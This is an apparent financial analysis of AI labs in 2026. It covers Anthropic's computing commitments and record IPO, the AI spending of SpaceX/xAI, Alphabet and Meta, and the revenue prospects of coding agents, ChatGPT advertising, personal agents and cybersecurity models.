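| $518bn | October 21 | Commitments over the next ten years | Radar Digital |
| $542bn to $567bn | October 26 | $417bn of computing deals lasting one to 20 years, plus $125bn to $150bn for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750bn | October 26 | At least $475bn of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
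| Roughly $800bn | October 28 | Computing commitments as a whole | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4bn | November 2 | Purchases and leases, with payments to 2045 | Rijo |
| $900.9bn | November 10 | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

The November totals come from Anthropic itself and are the best ones to use, but they are incomplete. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that the company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price. This is probably an update of the $125 billion to $150 billion that Forlini included.

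About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Payments total $70.7 billion in the first year, then average about $117 billion a year through 2030 and about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045.

Anthropic could avoid only some of this spending. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total, about 24%, is under agreements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions. Many of the conditions concern the suppliers, which may still need to raise money, find sites or get permits. If a supplier failed to do so, Anthropic wouldn't have to pay, but it also wouldn't get the capacity. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls in the first twelve months, so almost all of the bill for that period is firm.

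Much of the fixed bill goes to three cloud companies. Sean puts the minimum at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Google's figure was $114.5 billion a week earlier.

### The share sale

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough that the next day Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83, which raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the IPO a record. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion, and selling shareholders received the rest.

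Anthropic names seven companies that bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Their shares carry no votes, and the founders control just over half of the votes on most matters. All seven belong to the chip and cloud industries that Anthropic's spending supports, so this is the kind of circular financing described earlier. The $26.0 billion equals more than a third of what Anthropic owes under its commitments in the first twelve months. But outside investors put in more than three times as much at the same price, so the suppliers were not the only willing buyers.

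Trading began on November 19 at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The shares closed that day at just over $97. US share indexes hit seven-month lows at the time, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. By December 4 Anthropic's shares were at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

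At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's latest asking price of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annualized revenue. However, OpenAI reports sales net of its partners' share, and Anthropic's multiple would be higher if it did the same.

### Could Anthropic pay if sales stopped growing?

According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing orders around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it thinks possible. A simple calculation tests whether the commitments it has signed since then still fit that plan.

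Anthropic already had $131 billion and raised another $117.6 billion in November, for a total of about $249 billion before fees. Its costs other than computing were about $5 billion in the second quarter, a rate of $20 billion a year. If those costs stay the same and Anthropic pays all $451.6 billion in commitments due by the end of 2030, it would spend about $536 billion between October 2026 and December 2030.

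| Sales compared with the third quarter of 2026 | Revenue to the end of 2030 | Cash left at the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% lower | $231bn | Short by $57bn |
| The same | $288bn | About zero |
| 50% higher | $432bn | $145bn |

If its sales stayed flat for more than four years, Anthropic would use up its reserves around the end of 2030, just as its payments drop. That is a strong position for a company with $900 billion of commitments. Sales growth of 50% over the whole period, about what it achieved in the third quarter alone, would let it meet its payments comfortably.

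The calculation leaves out taxes and any computing beyond what Anthropic has already ordered. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing, especially if it pursues "closing the loop". But some of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable agreements might be cancelled or never take effect, and Anthropic could raise more money. A long stall would make raising money harder, since its investors have paid for growth.

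### Customers, suppliers and prices

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, according to Kahn, which would cover about 15% of the first year of its supplier commitments. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier, but they could also cut that spending quickly.

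Sacra reports that no customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest together supplied about 25%. Their share fell to 21% in the third quarter, an average of about $0.7 billion each. Losing a customer of that size would reduce Anthropic's sales by about 4%, well short of the 20% fall in the table above. A more serious danger is that many customers leave together because a rival has a better model, as happened to a mild degree in the third quarter.

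Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first, or learn about its business from what it orders. They also have reasons to keep it healthy, since they would lose a very large customer and part of their investment if it failed. The more likely problem is a shortage of capacity when everyone wants more. Anthropic also rents from other suppliers, including SpaceX, and has started a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and run data centers for it. That reduces its dependence on rivals but adds fixed costs of $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, before interest.

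Price competition could do more damage than any other risk because it would affect every customer at once. In the second quarter, Anthropic's best so far, a price cut of a little over 8% would have wiped out its operating profit if usage had stayed the same. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which makes its income more predictable but reduces what it earns on each sale. Lower prices would probably also lead customers to use more. Anthropic would then need more computing power, which it was already paying extra to rent at short notice in the third quarter.

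## Labs owned by larger companies: SpaceX, Google and Meta

Anthropic rents some of its computing power from a rival lab. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX, Google and Meta can all put money from their other businesses into AI, but in the third quarter of 2026 that money didn't cover AI spending at any of them.

The main reason is capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and their chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than doubled its capital spending in a year (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Meta nearly doubled its own (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). SpaceX spent more on equipment than it received in revenue (based on figures in Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*,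 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $127.6bn | $64.6bn | $14.6bn |
| Capital spending | $51.4bn | $34.9bn | $19.6bn |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 40% | 54% | 134% |
| Capital spending planned for all of 2026 | About $200bn | $135bn to $145bn | About $83bn to $88bn |

The last SpaceX figure is the sum of its spending in the first three quarters and its planned spending in the fourth. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told analysts in October that the company would spend $35 billion to $40 billion that quarter (Boucher 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*).

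### Starlink's profits and xAI's bills

SpaceX held its initial public offering in June 2026, and its shares began trading on June 12. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, gives the AI division's results for 2025 and early 2026. Those results include X, the social network xAI bought in 2025. SpaceX's Connectivity division is mostly Starlink, its satellite internet service.

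| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI revenue | $3.2bn | $0.8bn | $2.6bn | $7.6bn |
| AI operating result | -$6.4bn | -$2.5bn | -$1.3bn | About +$1bn (estimate) |
| AI capital spending | $12.7bn | $7.7bn | $15.8bn | $16.4bn |
| Connectivity operating profit | $4.4bn | $1.2bn | $1.7bn | $2.4bn |

Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidizing xAI. Starlink's 2025 profit was smaller than the AI division's operating loss, so SpaceX also drew on its cash and borrowed to fund the division and its new data centers. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter, when it had $29.1 billion of debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

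SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.8 billion in the third quarter. Connectivity supplied $2.4 billion of that, which leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together. The same calculation for the second quarter shows that rockets lost about $0.5 billion. If they lost a similar amount in the third, the AI division made an operating profit of about $1 billion.

The division spent $16.4 billion on equipment, far more than that profit. Accountants subtract only part of this spending from the profit, because they spread the cost of chips over the years the company uses them. Outside lenders will have to supply much of the difference. Bloomberg reported in October that SpaceX was negotiating a $40 billion financing plan backed by Nvidia chips, and Semafor put the expected yield at 7.75% or more, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending*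 (2026). SpaceX had not announced the plan. Analysts expect the company's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

SpaceX has sales targets as steep as any stand-alone lab's. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026), it forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, more than double the third-quarter figure. Musk has also predicted revenue of $1 trillion a year by 2030, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about 17 times the annualized third-quarter figure.

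### Renting Colossus to a rival

Much of the growth in SpaceX's AI revenue has come from renting out computers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, for capacity in xAI's Colossus and Colossus II data centers. The lease covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026), but either company could end the lease with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the full amount was not guaranteed.

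The two companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus describes two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. SpaceX's shareholders could find these terms only in Anthropic's filing. In June, SpaceX had cited the 90-day exit as its reason for not filing the original contracts.

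Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the original lease would cover the cost of the capacity in a month or two. It uses a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an earlier draft of the prospectus. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. At that price, the roughly one gigawatt in the two data centers would have cost $2.7 billion, but the AI division's capital spending was $20.4 billion in the 15 months to March 2026. At $1.25 billion a month, the lease would take more than 16 months to cover that spending, not counting electricity and staff. The comparison is rough, since SpaceX kept some of the capacity for itself, but a payback time of a year or more is much more plausible.

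One possible reason SpaceX rented scarce computing power to Anthropic, a competitor, is that Grok has too few customers to use it all. Another is that Anthropic was short of capacity and paid so well that renting out the chips was better for SpaceX than almost any use it could have made of them itself. In either case, xAI's data centers had a higher market value than its models. SpaceX says it kept enough computing power for its own models and was training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

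The accounts don't show how Grok itself is doing. SpaceX attributed the third-quarter growth mainly to new cloud contracts, its purchase of the coding company Cursor and wider use of Grok, but it reported all three within a single $7.0 billion line, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX can therefore report record AI revenue even if Grok falls behind, whereas a stand-alone lab would have trouble hiding a weak model from investors for long.

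The lease protects SpaceX if Grok loses customers to Claude, since Anthropic would then need more computers. It doesn't protect SpaceX if demand for AI falls generally, because Anthropic would probably drop its expensive short-term capacity first. In the same EconoTimes report, the telecoms analyst Craig Moffett says the investment boom cannot last unless businesses outside technology eventually pay for AI. SpaceX does not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from those businesses.

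Even a full-price lease can supply only part of the growth SpaceX has forecast. If Anthropic paid the original $1.25 billion a month in the third quarter and pays $3.1 billion a month in the first quarter of 2027, its quarterly payments would rise by about $5.6 billion, but SpaceX needs roughly $20 billion more. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, which has signed further cloud contracts.

Anthropic faces a different risk. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that either side can end the lease before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short lease term, and according to the prospectus, SpaceX may want the computers back for its own projects. SpaceX is most likely to want them back if Grok 5 succeeds, so Anthropic could lose capacity just as a competitor gets stronger. Ending the lease would also lose SpaceX its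 largest customer.

### Google's cash flow and its paper gains

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. Alphabet's was -$5.9 billion in the second quarter and -$9.1 billion in the third. Alphabet still made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter. But its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it issued $28.7 billion of notes and sold $12.4 billion of stock, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). In June, Alphabet had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, nearly as large as Anthropic's stock market listing.

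The gap between Alphabet's capital spending and its operating cash flow will probably widen. The company expects capital spending of $300 billion in 2027. Its operations brought in about $42 billion of cash in the third quarter, a rate of about $170 billion a year. Unless that rises, Alphabet will need about $130 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders next year. That is more than twice OpenAI's expected cash burn, which averages about $58 billion a year.

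Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told shareholders that AI was making people search more, that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search revenue growth has nonetheless slowed, from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Growth in ad clicks also slowed, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

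The better evidence of a return is Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI models to businesses. Its revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Some of the demand for its services is circular, since it comes from Anthropic, which Google partly owns.

Alphabet's stakes in other companies have affected its profits far more than Cloud has. It recorded a gain of $99.0 billion on them in the second quarter and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). The second-quarter gain was more than twice Alphabet's operating profit. That gain includes Anthropic, SpaceX and other holdings, so $99 billion is best read as an upper limit on Anthropic's contribution. Anthropic's funding round in May and SpaceX's listing probably raised the value of both companies that quarter.

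Alphabet can use these gains to pay for data centers only if it sells the shares or borrows against them. The stake is also a hedge, because it gains value if Claude takes customers from Gemini. Anthropic's shares have risen well above the May price since it listed, so Alphabet will probably report another large gain on them for the fourth quarter.

### Meta's returns come through advertising

Meta has no large cloud business, and advertising supplied 98% of its third-quarter revenue, so its AI spending has to pay off mainly through more ads or higher ad prices. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports a 10% rise in the number of ads shown and a 14% rise in their average price, which together account for the 26% growth in advertising revenue. Meta partly credits its AI-powered recommendation and advertising systems. Outsiders can't check how much those systems contributed, because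 prices also depend on how much advertisers have to spend.

Meta also told shareholders that its Muse models could process content more cheaply, but that result came from offline tests, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Free cash flow was -$2.1 billion, but legal settlements cost Meta billions of dollars in the same quarter, so AI spending may not explain the whole shortfall. Meta still raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast to $135 billion.

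### How much each company would have to cut

If AI sales disappoint and outside funding stops, Meta could end its cash outflow by cutting capital spending by 6%, and Alphabet by cutting it by 18%, based on third-quarter figures. Both would still be building data centers rapidly. SpaceX would probably have to cancel most of its expansion, because its operating profit was a seventh of its capital spending. OpenAI would have to cut its operating costs by more than half to break even, which would mean serving fewer customers or doing much less research.

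Contracts slow even the easier cuts. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, more than Anthropic's $900.9 billion. But Alphabet's total equals about two years of its revenue at the third-quarter pace, compared with 13 years for Anthropic.

A miss would still hurt Alphabet's profits after the spending stopped. If it buys $300 billion of equipment in 2027 and all of it lasts five years, depreciation will add $15 billion a quarter to its costs, more than a third of its current quarterly operating profit. Shareholders would suffer, but the lab would still have search revenue to fund it.

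A lab owned by a larger company also depends on businesses it doesn't control. Google could cut its AI budget if advertisers left, even while Gemini was doing well. AI may itself drive advertisers away, since people who get an answer from a chatbot see fewer search ads.

### What shareholders have done about the spending

Labs owned by larger companies still face pressure from investors over their spending. In August, SpaceX reported second-quarter capital spending of $18.4 billion, when analysts had expected about $13 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Revenue had nearly doubled in a year, but the shares fell 14%, which S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) attributed to heavy spending on AI infrastructure. The Next Web put the fall at 11%. In NPR's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), an analyst said AI was "basically eating up" Starlink's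 profits. The shares soon rebounded.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on October 28, erasing over $280 billion of market value. The drop is weaker evidence of how investors view AI spending, because Alphabet only confirmed its existing forecast for the year and search revenue grew 12%, below the expected 15%. The fund manager David Wagner blamed the businesses outside Cloud. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with shareholders' money. Both could be right, since a slowdown in search matters more when search is supposed to pay for $300 billion of equipment.

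Neither company backed down. SpaceX announced in October that it would double its quarterly capital spending, and Alphabet kept its plans for 2026. SpaceX's shareholders have little power to object, because Musk controls enough votes to choose the board. OpenAI's investors had more influence this autumn by refusing to invest. Alphabet's and SpaceX's investors will gain some of that influence as the companies rely more on selling shares and bonds.

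## The product lines meant to supply the growth

Shareholders and lenders are paying for this computing because the labs forecast that customers will buy what it produces. By late 2026, businesses were buying tens of billions of dollars' worth a year, much of it through coding agents. Advertising in ChatGPT was growing fast from a small base, while personal agents and cybersecurity models were too new to have much sales history.

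### Coding and office agents

A coding agent does tasks such as fixing a bug by reading the code, editing it and running tests. Customers mostly pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. In November, according to Sacra, Anthropic charged $4 for every million tokens that its Opus 5.5 model read and $20 for every million it wrote. An agent may call the model many times in one task, so a customer's bill can grow even if the customer adds no users.

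Anthropic needs business customers to supply most of the nearly $200 billion in revenue it has projected for 2028. It has no advertising revenue, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan for any in the prospectus. OpenAI had projected that businesses would supply more than half of its revenue by the end of 2026, and they did so in the third quarter, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. Half of that quarter's revenue is $5 billion, or $20 billion a year at that pace.

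Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, a year after its release, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that it passed $6 billion in March, $10 billion in April and $14 billion by June. It then almost stopped growing. TickerTrends, a data tracker, put it at $14.3 billion on July 6 and about the same three weeks later, and it did not pass $15 billion until mid-August. By then, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 20 million weekly users and was growing four times as fast as Claude Code.

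DoNews suggests that Claude Code had run through its easiest customers. Programmers are easy customers because they already work at a computer on well-defined tasks and can test an agent's work. But Codex was still finding plenty of customers among the same programmers, so competition is a better explanation than a shortage. The season may also have played a part, since Mowshowitz mentions claims that people use AI less in the third quarter.

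Claude Code accounted for less than a quarter of Anthropic's sales that July, about $14 billion of an annualized $65 billion. Coding as a whole made up a larger share, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools.

Far more people do office work than write code, but each office worker has brought in little money so far. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates other software, in January 2026. It told investors that Cowork caught on faster than Claude Code had at the same age. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic would need 11 million such users paying $75 a month to bring in $10 billion a year. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If every one of them spent $75 a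 month, Anthropic would receive about $420 million a year, which is less than each of its five largest customers pays in a single quarter.

Anthropic's own capacity has also limited sales. In the spring it was short of computing power, and three bugs made Claude Code worse for several weeks before the company found them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*. Customers put up with this while Claude Code was clearly the best agent available, but they had less reason to by August.

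### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman once called advertising a "last resort" for ChatGPT, according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. OpenAI was working on ads by late 2025. It delayed them that December, when Altman issued a "code red" ordering staff to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It announced the ads in January 2026 and began testing them in February.

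ChatGPT shows ads to people on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* reports that OpenAI promised not to show ads on the more expensive plans. OpenAI also published five advertising principles, the most important being that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and are shown separately from them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says people on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

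| Date in 2026 | Annualized advertising revenue |
| --- | --- |
| February | Test begins |
| End of August | $1 billion |
| Before the holiday shopping season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion |

The August figure comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which also reports tens of thousands of advertisers. Friar gave the two later figures at an event in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that brands spend heavily around Cyber Monday, so the last figure may be a holiday peak. The $2 billion figure is a safer guide to ad revenue in an ordinary month.

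Ads will probably bring in less than $1 billion in 2026, under 3% of OpenAI's revenue. They are also still too small to make up for a bad quarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion between August and the start of the holidays, and ads added no more than $1 billion to it. To supply even a tenth of the $350 billion that OpenAI forecasts for 2030, ads would have to grow almost twelvefold from December's pace.

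OpenAI has enough users for that, with more than a billion a week. It's less clear that the ads work. A few days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Large advertisers often pay for ads in a new outlet from an experimental budget, and OpenAI can keep that money only if the ads sell something. The tripling since August suggests that some advertisers are satisfied, but OpenAI also opened the system to many more countries in that time, which would have raised sales even if each advertiser spent the same.

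Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had worked for two years on safety policy and how the company built and priced its models, resigned in the week the test began. She wrote in the New York Times that OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She worries because people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought nobody was trying to sell them anything, though she doesn't object to advertising itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* stresses her doubt that OpenAI will keep its own rules once it depends on ad revenue.

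*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that ads could move into the answers. It quotes Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, who wrote that users might soon ask an ad questions directly before deciding on a purchase. OpenAI could allow this without breaking its rule about answers by counting the conversation as part of the ad, but a user might not notice the difference between that conversation and an ordinary answer.

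In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Those are the company's own measures from less than two months of a small test, and they don't address Hitzig's argument about what OpenAI will do later. Ads supplied at most 6% of its annualized revenue in December, so the company would be foolish to risk paying customers' trust for ad revenue now, but it would be much more tempted to do so if ads supplied a third.

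### Personal agents

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are agents for individuals. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Muse had a faster start. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA.

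These figures are user counts and prices, and neither company appears to have published a sales figure or a revenue target for its agent. OpenAI earns money from Dots only if they lead people to subscribe, upgrade or keep a subscription they would have cancelled. At $20 a month, OpenAI would need about 42 million new subscribers, roughly 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users, to add $10 billion a year. Offering Dots on the $20 plan also removed one reason to pay for the $200 plan.

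A flat fee is risky for the seller when the product works all day. At the list price of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, $20 buys 10 million input tokens. An agent that read 500,000 tokens of email and web pages a day would use those up in 20 days, not counting the text it writes. A lab's own costs are below its list prices, and it can save money by storing text the agent reads repeatedly. But the lab will probably still have to limit use or charge heavy users more, as Anthropic does with its $100 and $200 subscriptions.

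Meta has no comparable subscription business, so for now Muse probably has to pay for itself through advertising or by keeping people on Meta's services. Both companies also need users to trust an agent with their email and money. That takes more trust than using a chatbot, because an agent can spend the user's money by mistake, for example by buying the wrong plane ticket.

### Cybersecurity models

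The newest of the four lines is software that finds security flaws. OpenAI is still preparing its models for this market. Anthropic's Claude Security, which looks for flaws in a company's code and proposes fixes, is in public beta for Enterprise customers. Sacra gives no separate sales figure for it.

If labs charge for this work by the token, one inspection doesn't cost much. Suppose a large company has 10 million lines of code, at about ten tokens a line. Reading it all once with Fable 5.1, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $1,000. A thorough search might take a thousand times as much reading and cost $1 million. That could be cheap for a bank that wants to avoid a break-in, but even 1,000 such customers a year would bring in only $1 billion. Revenue from these searches becomes large only if customers search continually, or if labs charge for the protection instead of the tokens.

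Labs also have to turn some buyers away, because a model that helps a bank find its security flaws could also help a thief find them. Anthropic limits access to Mythos, its model for this work, to approved organizations. As these models improve, more customers will want them, and labs will have to screen buyers more carefully. None of the other three product lines has this problem to the same degree.

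### The case that demand will keep growing

Optimists expect most of the growth to come from customers the labs already have. The standard measure of this growth is net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then, counting anyone who left as zero. Anthropic's is about 900%, so customers who together spent $1 million a year ago now spend $9 million. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the retention figure applies to that quarter, the same customers spent about $12.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly three-quarters of Anthropic's sales.

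Anthropic says a business starts with one use of Claude and then adds others. Morningstar notes that customers are also deploying more agents, each of which takes more steps and so uses more tokens per task. In April, more than 1,000 Anthropic customers were spending over $1 million a year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts the number at nearly 2,000 by October.

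Anthropic's sales to large companies may still have plenty of room to grow. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic, so spending ten times as much would still be under 1%. Fried quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who says "We are so early" and points to the nearly $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend on software each year.

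Bajarin's figure for software spending can also make the labs' targets look harder to reach. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 and Anthropic's for 2028 add up to more than a third of it, though some of OpenAI's revenue would come from consumers and advertisers. Companies won't simply stop buying a third of their other software, so to reach the targets, the labs will probably have to win money that companies now spend on staff and contractors.

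For that, customers have to see a return. A survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain found that "the value didn't arrive" after many of them invested in AI, and 40% reported savings below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Savings below 10% can still be a good return. A company that spends 0.1% of its budget on Claude would do very well with savings of 1%, if both percentages refer to its total costs. Individual projects can pay off far more. Sacra cites an insurance process that PwC reported cutting from 10 weeks to 10 days. But Bain's survey of many companies is a better guide to future sales than the best project from PwC, which sells Claude to its clients.

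### The case that customers will pay less

Some companies were shocked by their AI bills in the spring of 2026. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, so either the consultant's figure is exaggerated or some of that revenue came from accidental spending that customers won't repeat. Altman called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

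Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported in June that some organizations had already cut back on Claude Code because of its cost. It advised companies to avoid long contracts and consider using models from several labs. Many businesses already use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work to whichever is better that month. Data from the payments company Ramp showed that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April. By autumn, OpenAI's business sales had doubled in a quarter, and it was still promoting Codex to win clients from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

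A lab can also drive customers away by competing with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Every product line Anthropic adds puts it in competition with some company that was buying its models.

The cheapest competition comes from Chinese labs, which release open-weight models, meaning that the trained parameters are public and anyone can run or modify them. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large one, in July 2026. American companies now host it in the United States and keep none of the customer's data, which removes the most obvious reason for a Western business to avoid it. Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX bought, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi, so it doesn't have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI when users choose Composer.

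OpenAI has sharply cut its prices for developers. In mid-August, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many labs' models, while Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth. This ranking is weak evidence of revenue, because an expensive model can earn more from fewer tokens, and OpenRouter's users are also the developers most likely to switch models.

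Some of Anthropic's sales may be helping its rivals. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some experts think much of this revenue comes from distillation, in which a developer buys a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Anthropic would lose revenue by cutting these customers off, but if it keeps serving them, it may soon face cheaper competitors trained on Claude's answers.

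### What happens when the price halves

Optimists and sceptics agree that the price of a given task will fall, but disagree about how much customers will then increase their use of AI. Suppose a customer uses 1 billion tokens a month at $10 per million, and the lab spends $4 per million on computing.

| | Before | Price halves, use doubles | Price halves, use triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens used, in millions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
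| Price per million | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Revenue | $10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Left over if computing still costs $4 per million | $6,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Left over if computing falls to $2 per million | $6,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |

If a lab halves its prices and use doubles, it does twice the work for the same revenue. If use triples, revenue grows by half, but the lab makes less profit than before unless its costs have also fallen. Price cuts can therefore help a lab meet a revenue target but leave it with less money for research.

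Anthropic says that customers pay about 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A customer who switches must therefore run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. In general, if the price falls by a fraction *c*, use must be multiplied by 1/(1 − *c*) to keep revenue steady.

Actual price cuts had been much smaller than that by September. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, assuming customers had used the models just as much. So the average price fell by about 3% while use grew by about 52%. This gives the optimists some support, but it is limited because Anthropic was still selling Opus 5 in mid-August, and the effect of the cheaper model will mostly show up in the fourth quarter.

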